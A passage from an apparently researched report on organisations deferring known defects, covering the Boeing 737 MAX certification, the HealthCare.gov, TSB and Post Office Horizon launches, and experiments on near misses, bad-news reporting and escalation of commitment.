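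On 28 October 2018 a bad sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to use the cutout switches. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft without knowing what had happened. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which killed 157 people.

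The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of what Boeing and the FAA knew. It draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing's or the FAA's own documents record the three findings below, so they don't depend on how the report presents them.

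### The ten-second response

In 2012 Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would cope if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it should not. Pilots typically responded in about four seconds. One test pilot took more than ten, and Boeing recorded the result as catastrophic because he could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed.

Boeing's engineers repeated this result in internal documents for years. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, several Boeing employees who represented the FAA in the certification knew about it, but nobody told the agency.

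Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the certification category for failures that make the crew's work harder but should not destroy the aircraft. A "catastrophic" failure must be extremely improbable, and no single fault may cause it. Under the lower rating, MCAS could rely on one sensor, and Boeing did not have to do the most detailed analysis of what might go wrong.

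The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within a few seconds. One pilot took ten seconds in a test, which cast doubt on that assumption, but Boeing relied on the same assumption to treat the result as an unusually slow case. The result showed that safety depended on how often pilots would be this slow. A single pilot's response could not establish that, but Boeing could have investigated it by testing a larger number of ordinary airline pilots.

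Boeing said it had followed standard industry assumptions and FAA guidance on how quickly pilots respond. But the NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In the accidents, the same faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews had to sort out several apparent problems at once. Indonesia's investigators also concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were wrong.

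The finding became more serious in 2016, when Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased how far it could move the stabiliser at each activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The rating should have been reviewed then, because the result had been recorded for a weaker version, but it stayed the same.

### The alert that did not work

Boeing intended every 737 MAX to show pilots an "AOA DISAGREE" message if the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. In 2017, a few months after deliveries began, its engineers discovered that the display software showed the message only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional gauge. The message therefore did not work on about four in five aircraft.

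Boeing's specialists reviewed the defect and decided that it did not affect safety, because pilots had all the information they needed without the alert. They scheduled the correction for the next planned display software update, in 2020. Boeing continued to deliver aircraft with the fault and did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after the Lion Air crash. At least one employee representing the FAA knew about the fault before the crash, but Boeing said its senior leaders did not.

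Boeing's delay in fixing the missing alert is easier to defend than its failure to tell airlines about it promptly. The alert could not have stopped MCAS, and crews were not expected to fly differently because of it. After the first crash, the FAA also rated the missing alert as low risk. But the agency said Boeing could have reduced confusion by telling airlines sooner, and a message to them would have taken very little effort.

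Indonesia's investigators found that without the alert, the crew of the 28 October flight could not report a sensor disagreement, which made it harder for mechanics to identify the faulty part before the next day's flight. Airlines also had manuals that described the alert as working, so a pilot or mechanic who trusted the manual could take a blank display as a sign that the sensors agreed.

Boeing's reviewers had treated the alert as information for pilots. That was reasonable on earlier 737s, but on the MAX, software could also move the stabiliser in response to a wrong sensor reading. The defect looked minor partly because the reviewers assessed it separately from that software.

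### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to add instructions to their manuals about unwanted stabiliser movement, including the use of the cutout switches. The directive did not name MCAS, which many pilots had never heard of. Boeing started work on a software correction.

On 3 December 2018, FAA engineers estimated that there would be about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if MCAS was not corrected. The agency concluded that the software had to change, and that its November instructions gave enough protection until then. It did not publish the estimate, which became public at a congressional hearing a year later.

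The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes, despite which it let the aircraft fly, covered several decades and a fleet expected to reach about 4,800 aircraft. Only about 350 were flying at the time. If each aircraft serves for 30 years and the risk is the same every year, the estimate implies roughly a 2 percent chance of a crash in the first six months. The FAA could argue from this that a short wait for the software was tolerable, although 2 percent is a very high risk by the standards of modern airlines.

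The estimate also assumed that only 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. By then, a faulty sensor was known to have triggered MCAS on two flights. One had crashed, and the other had survived with the help of a third pilot. If half of all crews failed, the expected number of crashes in those six months would be 50 times higher, or about one. The only experience available did not support the 1 in 100 figure, although two flights are far too few to establish a rate and the new instructions should have improved crews' odds.

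The Ethiopian crew cut power to the stabiliser, as instructed. According to the interim investigation report, they then could not turn the manual wheel that moves it because the aircraft was flying so fast. Power to the stabiliser came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The restriction meant to make the defect tolerable did not cover this situation.

After the second crash, regulators applied different burdens of proof. China grounded the MAX the next day, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA said it had no data to justify a grounding and waited until 13 March, when satellite tracking showed that the two flights had followed similar paths. Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator that summer, later conceded to Congress that the decision to rely on the interim instructions had not achieved the necessary result.

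### Certification by the manufacturer's own staff

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. Boeing pays its authorised representatives, but they act for the FAA when they do this work. When the 737 MAX crashed, fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing organisation of about 1,500 people. In later surveys, some of those people reported pressure from managers.

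This arrangement helps explain why the regulator never learned of the 2012 test or the missing alert. In each case somebody who represented the FAA knew, but the information stayed inside Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The panel thought the FAA knew too little about the system to judge for itself whether Boeing's safety work was adequate.

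Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the MAX's certification complied with the regulations. The House committee's staff argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations were defective. In January 2020, however, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary found delegation sound in principle and doubted that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer.

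Delegation cannot explain the decision to keep the fleet flying after the first crash. The FAA's own engineers made the December estimate, so the agency had the information and misjudged it. More independent staff would help only if they also questioned the assumption about pilots.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) presents the MAX as a case of Vaughan's normalization of deviance, because Boeing gave MCAS more power in stages and judged each change acceptable. The theory describes the growth of the software well. It fits the three findings less well, because nobody at Boeing watched the same damage recur and gradually raised the limit on how much was acceptable. Different people assessed different problems, and each assessment depended on pilots coping. The DC-10 is closer to Vaughan's pattern, with a failure in 1970, a repair, and a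 second failure in 1972 that people survived.

### The 2020 law and the 737 MAX 7

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, a month after the FAA let the MAX fly again. By then, Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each event, and had made the disagree alert work on every aircraft. Pilots also had to train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had designed the MAX to avoid.

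The law requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. Before delegating approval of a critical design feature, the FAA must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. The agency also approves each employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with these employees can face penalties. These rules directly address the ten-second result, but they would do less about a defect like the missing alert, which Boeing found after certification and did not consider critical.

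The law also set a deadline of December 2022, after which new airliners would need a more modern system for alerting crews. Boeing had not finished certifying the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10. Congress exempted both just before the deadline, on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet.

A new finding then delayed both models. Boeing discovered that the MAX's engine anti-ice system could overheat the air inlet if pilots left it on too long in dry air. Pieces of the inlet could then break off and hit the fuselage. In August 2023 the FAA ordered pilots of MAX aircraft already in service to switch the system off within five minutes of leaving icing conditions. No such failure had happened in flight, but safety again depended on pilots remembering to act, this time without an alert.

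Boeing asked the FAA to certify the MAX 7 with the same defect, under an exemption lasting until May 2026, while Boeing designed a permanent fix. On 5 January 2024, while the request was pending, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9. The accident was unrelated to the defect, but it drew attention to Boeing's request. Pilots' unions and Senator Tammy Duckworth opposed the request, and Boeing withdrew it at the end of January.

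The aircraft already in service kept flying with the five-minute limit, although Boeing had to correct the defect before selling a new version. Grounding hundreds of aircraft would have disrupted airlines immediately, whereas holding back the MAX 7 mainly affected Boeing and the customers waiting for it. The correction took longer than planned. In July 2025 Boeing moved the expected certification of the MAX 7 and MAX 10 into 2026, and neither had been approved when that year began.

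## Inquiries into failed software launches

Most software does not need outside certification before people use it, so the organisation that builds or buys it usually decides which known defects can wait. After three launches failed, investigators obtained the defect lists and test results. The launches differ in how soon anyone recognised the failure and how much the organisation could undo.

| Launch | Failure recognised | Could be undone | Could not be undone |
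|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov, 2013 | Within hours | Most of the site's faults, in two months | Weeks of lost enrolment |
| TSB bank, 2018 | Within hours | Lost service, over several months | The transfer of live accounts |
| Post Office Horizon, 1999 | In court, after 20 years | Errors in the code | Years in prison, ruined lives |

### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov is the US government website where people buy private health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) planned to open it to residents of 36 states on 1 October 2013. The inspector general's office of the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees CMS, interviewed 86 officials and contractors to find out why the launch failed (HHS OIG, 2017).

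CMS received 18 detailed written warnings about the project between July 2011 and July 2013, but they went to different people. The consultancy TurningPoint wrote 11 technical reports that only technical staff saw, including one that listed inadequate capacity planning for the site among the ten greatest risks. McKinsey's recommendations went only to senior officials, and the engineer in charge of the build said his staff didn't know the recommendations existed. By the summer of 2013, bad reports were so common that they no longer caused alarm.

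In July a simple tool for opening accounts early missed its launch date, and a week later CMS found 105 defects in it. The agency more than doubled its staff on the project and cut functions from the first release. It postponed the Spanish-language site, the site for small businesses and a tool for browsing insurance plans that had shown inaccurate information in tests.

CMS never completed an end-to-end test, in which testers follow an application through every part of the system, because the parts arrived too late. Its technical team prioritised opening on time over testing. One official described the launch as a test and expected to fix problems afterwards, as the agency had done with other large programmes.

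On 26 September, CMS officials ran a limited performance test and found that the site could support far fewer simultaneous users than planned. They immediately asked the hosting contractor to double the computing capacity within 72 hours. The contractor rented planes to bring in equipment and added more capacity than they had asked for. By 30 September, a technical official had told the head of CMS that capacity was no longer a critical problem.

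CMS therefore acted on the test result, but mostly treated a software problem as a shortage of hardware. After the launch, it found that some operations queried the database more than 100 times when one or two queries should have been enough, and that each query fetched about ten times as much information as necessary. Together, these faults could make an operation move at least 500 times as much data as it needed, which was too much for doubling the hardware to offset.

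The agency handled unfinished security tests more formally. Its chief information security officer objected on 24 September that the main part of the site did not reasonably meet security requirements. Three days later the head of CMS authorised it to operate for six months, on condition that staff monitored it and finished the tests. They ran more tests in December, and CMS issued a full authorisation in March 2014. Someone was therefore responsible for the deferred work and had a deadline for it, but later repairs could not have recovered any personal data stolen in the meantime.

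No one at CMS seriously discussed delaying the launch. Some staff thought the law set the launch date, but it only required insurance cover to begin by 1 January 2014. Others feared that a delay would help opponents in Congress repeal the law. The main contractor didn't ask for more time because the White House had publicly promised 1 October. The agency had delayed a launch before, opening the website for Medicare's drug plans three weeks late.

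On the first day, HealthCare.gov had 250,000 simultaneous users, five times as many as expected, and outages began within two hours. The login system failed first, and engineers could not see how serious the faults behind it were until they had repaired it. The login contractor said it had planned for less traffic because it expected visitors to browse plans without an account, using the tool that CMS had postponed. CMS officials answered that the tool would have required an account anyway. In either case, neither side had checked how postponing the tool would affect the login system.

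Only six people managed to choose a plan on the day HealthCare.gov launched. CMS brought in new managers and engineers from technology firms, and the site went from working 42 percent of the time in early November to over 90 percent by the end of the month. It could then support about 35,000 users at once, far fewer than had arrived on the first day, and CMS put any users beyond that limit in an online queue. About 1.2 million people had chosen a plan by 28 December. Most of the harm was reversible because the legal deadline was three months after launch, so someone who failed to enrol in October could try again in December and still have insurance in January.

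### TSB

TSB, a British bank with about five million customers, rented its systems from its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move it to a platform run by Sabadell's technology company, Sabis. TSB had postponed the move from November 2017 and had to keep paying Lloyds until it left. It transferred its customers' accounts over a weekend in April 2018. The board then hired the law firm Slaughter and May (2019) to investigate the move.

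The law firm counted the defects in the project's tracking system. Tech Monitor reported that 5,359 were open twelve days before the transfer, 840 of them in the two most serious grades. On the day the new system went live, 4,424 were still open. TSB disputed this count, but its own was 4,396. Staff had reduced the backlog by 935 in twelve days and at that rate would have needed about eight more weeks to clear the rest.

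According to QA Financial, the investigation found that more than 2,000 defects related to testing were open at TSB's launch, while the board had heard about only 800. Directors can't judge the combined risk from a summary that omits more than half the defects.

The board also didn't know that Sabis had tested only one of the new platform's two data centres. Sabis did this to avoid interrupting customers' use of cash machines, according to FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*, but testing one centre could not show how the two would perform together. Paul Pester, TSB's chief executive at the time, said in the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* that Sabis had "rolled the dice" and that he and the board would never have gone ahead if they had known.

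Pester had left the bank a few months after the failure, so he had reason to blame the supplier. The investigators also criticised the board for not asking some common-sense questions. Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration report finds* quotes their conclusion that the platform was not ready for all of TSB's customers and that Sabis was not ready to run it. IBM, which TSB called in during the crisis, had earlier found no evidence of rigorous criteria for going live. Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration* records TSB's objection that IBM formed this view after only three days, but the investigators largely agreed with IBM after a longer review.

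When a team rolls back ordinary software, it reinstalls the old version, which uses the same data. TSB, however, had moved its data to a new platform. Once customers were paying bills and receiving wages there, the account records on the Lloyds systems were out of date. To return, TSB would have had to copy every new transaction from an unstable platform back into a different system, then check the result against payments other banks had already processed. Its last easy chance to turn back was before customers regained access to their accounts.

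About 1.9 million TSB customers could not get into their accounts, although the bank says it transferred every account correctly "to the penny". QA Financial put the cost to the bank at £330 million. TSB did not return to normal operation until December 2018. Britain's two main bank regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined it a total of £48.65 million in 2022. The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank supervised Sabis properly.

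### The Horizon acceptance incidents

ICL Pathway, now part of Fujitsu, built the Post Office's Horizon system, which records sales in branches and calculates how much money each branch should hold. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, depended on it for their accounts. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the rollout ran from about September 1999 to early 2002.

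The inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, covers the victims and their compensation. The inquiry's chair wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that the volumes on how the scandal happened were still some months away. They had not appeared by late 2026, so there are no official conclusions yet about the decision to launch. Old memories are also unreliable, as the Post Office pointed out to the inquiry, so the contracts and forms from 1999 are the best evidence.

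The Post Office tested Horizon in about 300 branches that year. Computer Weekly reported that it caused "difficulties and trauma" for subpostmasters trying to balance their accounts. Their representatives warned that "a tragedy was not far away", according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office and subpostmaster federation given huge red flag over Horizon problems*.

Staff recorded faults as "acceptance incidents", which could stop the Post Office from accepting the system. Incident 376 concerned transactions that went missing on their way to the Post Office's central computers, so a branch's accounts there did not match those the branch had produced. Baines (1999), who worked on the Post Office's side of the contract, sent the incident form to the Post Office's lawyers that August. The form included a warning that a subpostmaster might be asked to account for an error the system had made.

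ICL Pathway agreed there was a fault but said the branch's accounts were correct and only the central copy was incomplete. It found the problem in about 1 percent of branches each week and accepted that this was far too many for a network of 20,000. It introduced a fix on 2 August and proposed to keep monitoring the results.

Baines also enclosed a list of 16 incidents whose severity was in dispute. The Post Office rated four of them high or close to it, and the rest medium. ICL Pathway rated none above low and considered some already closed. The Post Office's rating was higher in every case, though the list doesn't show how often the two sides agreed on other incidents. Both sides had a financial reason to argue about the ratings. A high rating could hold up acceptance, while a medium fault only needed an agreed timetable for repair, according to a note of a 1999 meeting published by the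 Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry.

On 20 August the two sides agreed that Horizon had not passed. They arranged a second test for September but limited which parts of the system it would cover and which faults could count against Horizon. On 24 September they signed a new agreement, which a solicitor sent to Baines (Ostberg, 1999, *Documents relating to the Second Supplemental Agreement*). Under the agreement, acceptance was "deemed" to have been achieved that day and national rollout could begin, although 13 incidents, including incident 376, remained open.

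The agreement contained some sensible precautions. Each open incident had a repair plan, although ICL Pathway promised only "reasonable endeavours" to carry it out. The Post Office could postpone the next stage of the rollout if the system missed targets set for November and early 2000. Each week, the Post Office would also rebuild every branch's accounts from individual transactions and compare them with Horizon's version. ICL Pathway would pay £228,000 for this work, plus £229 for each discrepancy.

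On paper, this deferral was more careful than those at CMS or TSB. But the weekly comparison would end after four satisfactory weeks once ICL Pathway had installed a permanent check. The comparison could find a transaction missing from one record but not a false transaction that appeared in both. The agreement also protected the Post Office against losses caused by the unfinished work, but subpostmasters, who might have to repay money that had never gone missing, were not parties to it.

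Anthony Oppenheim, formerly ICL Pathway's commercial and finance director, told the inquiry that terms in a later agreement between the same companies probably affected how Horizon was run, to the detriment of subpostmasters (*Third Witness Statement of Anthony Oppenheim*, 2024). This is an admission from the supplier's side, though he was also drawing attention to terms that the Post Office had accepted.

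### Prosecutions based on Horizon's figures

When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to repay it. It also prosecuted people for theft, fraud and false accounting, using the system's figures as evidence that money was missing. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters therefore had to cast doubt on a system whose records they could not examine, while the Post Office and its supplier held the list of the system's faults.

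The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that the inquiry estimated about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. The inquiry also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

Nobody has shown that incident 376 caused these convictions. Horizon had many errors, some of which appeared long after 1999, and ICL Pathway may have been right that this one left the branch's own accounts intact. The incident matters because it established, before the national rollout, that the system could produce discrepancies that were nobody's fault, which anyone deciding whether to prosecute needed to know. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose problems with it to defendants.

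The Post Office also misread later evidence. It commissioned an internal report when subpostmasters blamed the software for the losses. Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report* describes how the report's author never investigated the alleged faults and relied on reassurances from the Post Office's technology staff and Fujitsu. A shortfall looked the same whether the cause was theft, a mistake or a software error. The growing number of cases should have made managers suspect the software, but as long as they assumed the system was sound, they could interpret each case as proof that it was catching thieves.

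The High Court established in 2019 that Horizon was prone to errors. Engineers had corrected individual faults long before then, but those fixes did not overturn postmasters' convictions. Courts, hearing appeals in groups, had overturned only about 100 by early 2024, and Parliament then passed a law to quash most of the rest. By the end of September 2026, compensation had reached £1,731 million for more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

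### Ordinary releases with known bugs

Most software goes into use with known bugs and does little harm. According to an internal Microsoft memo from 2000, Windows 2000 had more than 63,000 potential defects just before it went on sale. An automatic checking tool had flagged many of these, and Windows 2000 became known as one of the company's more reliable systems. A total such as TSB's 4,424 is therefore a poor measure of danger without information about what the defects can do.

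Teams usually limit the harm by releasing to a few people first, watching for complaints and keeping the old version available. IBM described to TSB how another financial firm had moved to a new banking platform. According to Computer Weekly, the firm ran several trial transfers, reversed them and repaired the faults. It then opened the platform to project members, staff and selected customers before everyone else. IBM was describing its own project and may have chosen a flattering example. Even so, this sequence gave the firm several chances to stop, which TSB did not have.

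TSB moved some services early, including cash machines and its mobile app, IT Europa reported. It still transferred most customers' accounts in one event. CMS opened its site to 36 states on the same morning. The Post Office came closest to ordinary practice, with a trial in 300 branches and a rollout lasting more than two years. That gradual start gave little protection because people interpreted the errors as dishonesty. A small release helps only if the organisation can recognise a failure when it happens. A website that won't open is obviously broken, but a subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall could easily believe that they had made a mistake.

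### How small deferrals accumulate

Grading a defect partly by how often it occurs can be misleading when a system is about to grow. ICL Pathway proposed to close incident 376 once it affected no more than 0.1 percent of branches a week. During the trial, the fault was affecting three branches a week, or 1 percent of about 300. At 0.1 percent of the full network, it would affect 20. The incident could therefore have gone from high severity to closed while the number of branches affected each week rose almost sevenfold and the fault remained just as serious for each of them.

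A joint analysis of helpdesk calls in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Acceptance Incident Numbers 298 and 376* also based the severity of screen freezes on how often they happened. Staff told users to restart the computer, a workaround that let them carry on but did not correct the fault. Workarounds often justify a lower severity grade, and each one may be adequate when only a few people need it.

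Many workarounds depend on the same people, so a reviewer who considers defects one at a time can count the same helpdesk as the workaround for dozens of them. CMS planned to send applicants to its call centres if the website failed, and when it did, callers faced long waits. ITPro's *TSB’s IT disaster pinned on ‘big bang’ approach to migration* reported that TSB's technical problems also caused a surge in enquiries, which made the disruption worse.

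Horizon's incident list had a worse combination: a fault in the accounting data, training that had not taught managers to complete their accounts, and a helpdesk that could not support the network. A subpostmaster affected by all three would have a discrepancy caused by the system, too little training to recognise it, and nobody able to explain it. The Post Office's programme director, Bruce McNiven, connected the training problem with the helpdesk problem. In August 1999 he refused to lower the severity of the training incident, partly because the apparent improvement depended on help from the Post Office's own field staff. The September agreement still gave each incident a separate repair plan and separate conditions for closure.

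Many defects that each carry a small risk can together carry a large one, even if they are unrelated. Suppose that each of TSB's 840 most serious defects had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a major failure. Each defect would look acceptable on its own, but the chance of at least one major failure would be about 57 percent. The true figure could be higher or lower, because some defects make others worse and some share a cause that one repair would remove, and sorting the list by severity doesn't show which defects are related in these ways.

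Organisations that postpone repairs until after launch assume that engineers will have time to make them. If the launch goes badly, the engineers spend that time on emergencies. CMS told the White House that the Spanish-language version of HealthCare.gov would be ready by 15 October, but it was not working until early December. The small-business site slipped from October to November and then to the following year. Both delays were understandable, since the main site needed the engineers more. But CMS had judged it safe to postpone those functions because it assumed the wait would be short, even though it already knew that the rest of the project was months behind.

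## Experiments on near misses, bad news and past decisions

To study how a single fact affects a decision, psychologists and management researchers give people a written scenario and change one detail for some of them, such as making the flight record cleaner or having a different person deliver the warning. Accident investigators can't rerun a real launch this way. The researchers assign the versions at random, so a clear difference between the groups' decisions probably comes from the changed detail.

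### Judging a decision by how it turned out

In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to judge 15 medical decisions. The cases differed only in who had made the decision and whether it had turned out well. Students rated the same decision more highly after a success, even though they said outcomes should not affect such judgments. This tendency is called outcome bias.

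Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of this experiment online with 692 adults, each of whom read only one version. In each version, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. If survivors gain the full five years, the operation adds almost four years on average, so it was a reasonable choice whatever the outcome. Participants rated the decision to operate from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

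| Who decided | Average rating if the operation succeeded | Average rating if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The gap was 1.1 standard deviations for physicians and 0.77 for patients, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Baron and Hershey found gaps of about 0.5 and 0.2 for the same case. Their sample was tiny, and students who saw both versions could remember their first rating and repeat it.

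Most of the 692 participants thought the outcome should count in judging the decision. That can make sense in ordinary life, where a bad result may reveal that the decision-maker overlooked something, but in this experiment everyone knew the odds. Only 44 people said the outcome should not count, and they still rated successful decisions higher. Nobody rated the decision without learning the result, so the experiment can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

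After a failure, participants judged physicians more harshly than patients, but after a success they rated the two about equally. Launch managers are more like the physicians because they usually take risks on other people's behalf. Investigators are therefore likely to judge the same deferral more harshly after a disaster than after a safe flight.

A near miss ends well, so people may give the decision-maker credit for what was luck. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested this with students and with NASA employees and contractors. Participants read about a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, and then rated the manager. According to *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011), a Harvard Business Review article, the manager had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw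 uninvestigated because time was short. In the near-miss version, the flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft could still send data because it happened to be well placed relative to the sun.

The manager received similar ratings for the near miss and the success, but significantly different ratings for the failure. People who worked in the space industry showed the same pattern. An organisation that judges its managers this way will reward someone who defers a dangerous finding if no failure follows, and will have little reason to look at the finding again.

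### Calculated risk and felt risk

Dillon and Tinsley then examined what people do after a near miss. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive or stay put. According to the 2011 article, the forecast gave a 95 percent chance of a severe storm, and driving through one carried a 40 percent chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Everyone saw the failure data, but only the near-miss group read an extra paragraph saying that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed.

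About three-quarters of the near-miss group chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of the others. Both groups put the chance of wheel failure at 40 percent, so the extra paragraph affected their decision but not their estimate of the risk.

Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing calculated risk, which is the probability a person works out or reads from data, from felt risk, which is how dangerous the situation seems. They suggest that people calculate risk by following rules but feel it through association. Someone who associates a storm with safe arrivals feels less threatened by it, even if they can still state the odds.

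One objection is that safe drives are evidence about the risk, so a sensible person should learn from them. How much depends on how uncertain the original estimate was. Suppose an engineer thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or 40 percent, an average of 25 percent. Under the rules of probability, that average falls to 22 percent after one safe drive and to about 13 percent after five in a row. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants had lowered their estimates in this way, and concluded that they felt safer without necessarily having done so.

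When a written acceptance rationale requires a probability, the people signing it may give the same figure before and after a near miss, such as a shuttle flight that came back with damaged seals, even though they have become much more willing to proceed.

In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, Kirshner (2021) attributes the effect to base-rate neglect, the tendency to pay too little attention to how often something generally happens. Concrete detail draws attention to the particular case, so his four studies tested whether people neglect base rates more when they think about an event in detail. If he is right, a vivid account of the last flight could lead reviewers to pay less attention to the overall failure rate.

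### When a near miss makes people more careful

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, argue that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People who see a disaster that did not occur conclude that they can withstand the hazard and take fewer precautions, while those who see a disaster that almost happened conclude that they are vulnerable and take more.

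After a storm, a homeowner might hear that the house was undamaged, or that a falling tree missed the bedroom by a metre. Both descriptions can be true of the same storm, but only the second makes the homeowner picture the house being hit.

Tinsley and her colleagues found the pattern in decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and running an oil rig in the path of a storm. Participants' knowledge of such hazards varied. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) described the same complacency in earlier work, in which both professional risk experts and members of the public behaved less protectively after near misses involving floods and hurricanes.

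Evidence from a real evacuation is less clear. Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina in 1996 but struck North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Dillon's *Close encounters* recounts that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who had evacuated unnecessarily would ignore the next warning, and did not find one. This doesn't directly contradict the experiments, because someone who evacuates unnecessarily learns that a warning was wrong, whereas someone who stays and survives learns that staying seemed safe. But it shows that an uneventful outcome doesn't always make people complacent.

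### Holding back bad news

A manager can misjudge a finding only if someone has reported it. Researchers who study software projects use the term "mum effect" for people's reluctance to report that a project is in trouble.

Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, adapted a theory of whistleblowing to explain people's reluctance to report problems. In their model, someone who notices a problem judges that it ought to be reported, feels personally responsible for reporting it and so becomes less reluctant to speak. To test this, they gave participants a scenario about a troubled project and varied how much damage silence would do and how much wrongdoing was involved. They asked separately about reporting to people inside and outside the organisation.

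Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment almost exactly in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, but reproduced only part of the sequence. Participants who thought the project's status ought to be reported felt more responsible for reporting it, but only inside the organisation. Seeing more risk did not necessarily make them think the status ought to be reported, and seeing wrongdoing did not significantly affect their sense of responsibility.

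In the last step, people who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command about the problem, whereas in the original study they were less reluctant. The researchers suspect that corporate scandals and new laws in the intervening years had changed how people think about reporting. The result could also be due to chance, or responsible people might want to solve the problem before telling their boss. Until someone tests these explanations, a manager can't assume that making staff feel responsible for quality will lead them to report more bad news to their superiors.

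### Hearing the news and carrying on

In the deaf effect, the decision-maker receives the report and continues anyway. This is closer to deferral than the mum effect is. Michael Cuellar's dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009), describes decision-makers who regard the news as irrelevant and so ignore or overrule it. The effect was more common when decision-makers had an illusion of control over the project or thought internal politics were intense.

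An earlier role-playing experiment, *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), tested what makes a report seem relevant. Participants who thought the report was relevant were willing to scale the project back. That judgement depended largely on the reporter's credibility and gender, so participants could disregard a technical warning because of who delivered it.

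Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project*, also considered whether reporting problems was part of the messenger's job. Participants in their laboratory experiment tended to disregard a messenger who lacked that role or did not seem credible, because they saw the message as less relevant and the risk as lower. Men were more willing than women to take the risk and more likely to ignore the warning. These gender differences appeared in role-playing and may not hold for managers chosen and trained for the job.

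*Deaf effect for risk warnings* examines two possible reasons why project owners sometimes ignore warnings even from an internal auditor, whose job is to give them. An owner may feel able to control the risk, or may see the auditor as an opponent trying to expose failures.

These explanations only partly fit the Challenger case. Thiokol's engineers had the expertise and the official role to give a warning, but that was not enough when they also had the burden of proof.

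### Sticking with an earlier decision

Whenever an organisation defers a finding, someone has signed off on the decision to let it wait. Barry Staw's research on escalation of commitment suggests that this person may find it harder than a newcomer to reverse that decision. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a company executive dividing money between two product lines. Some chose which line would receive an initial $10 million, while others were told that someone else had chosen. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen line had done either well or badly, and allocated another $20 million.

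Students who had made the first choice and seen it fail put about $13 million of the new money into the same line, compared with roughly $8 million to $9.5 million in the other three groups. Poor results alone made little difference to students who had inherited the decision, so Staw concluded that those who had made it themselves were trying to justify it.

Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results:

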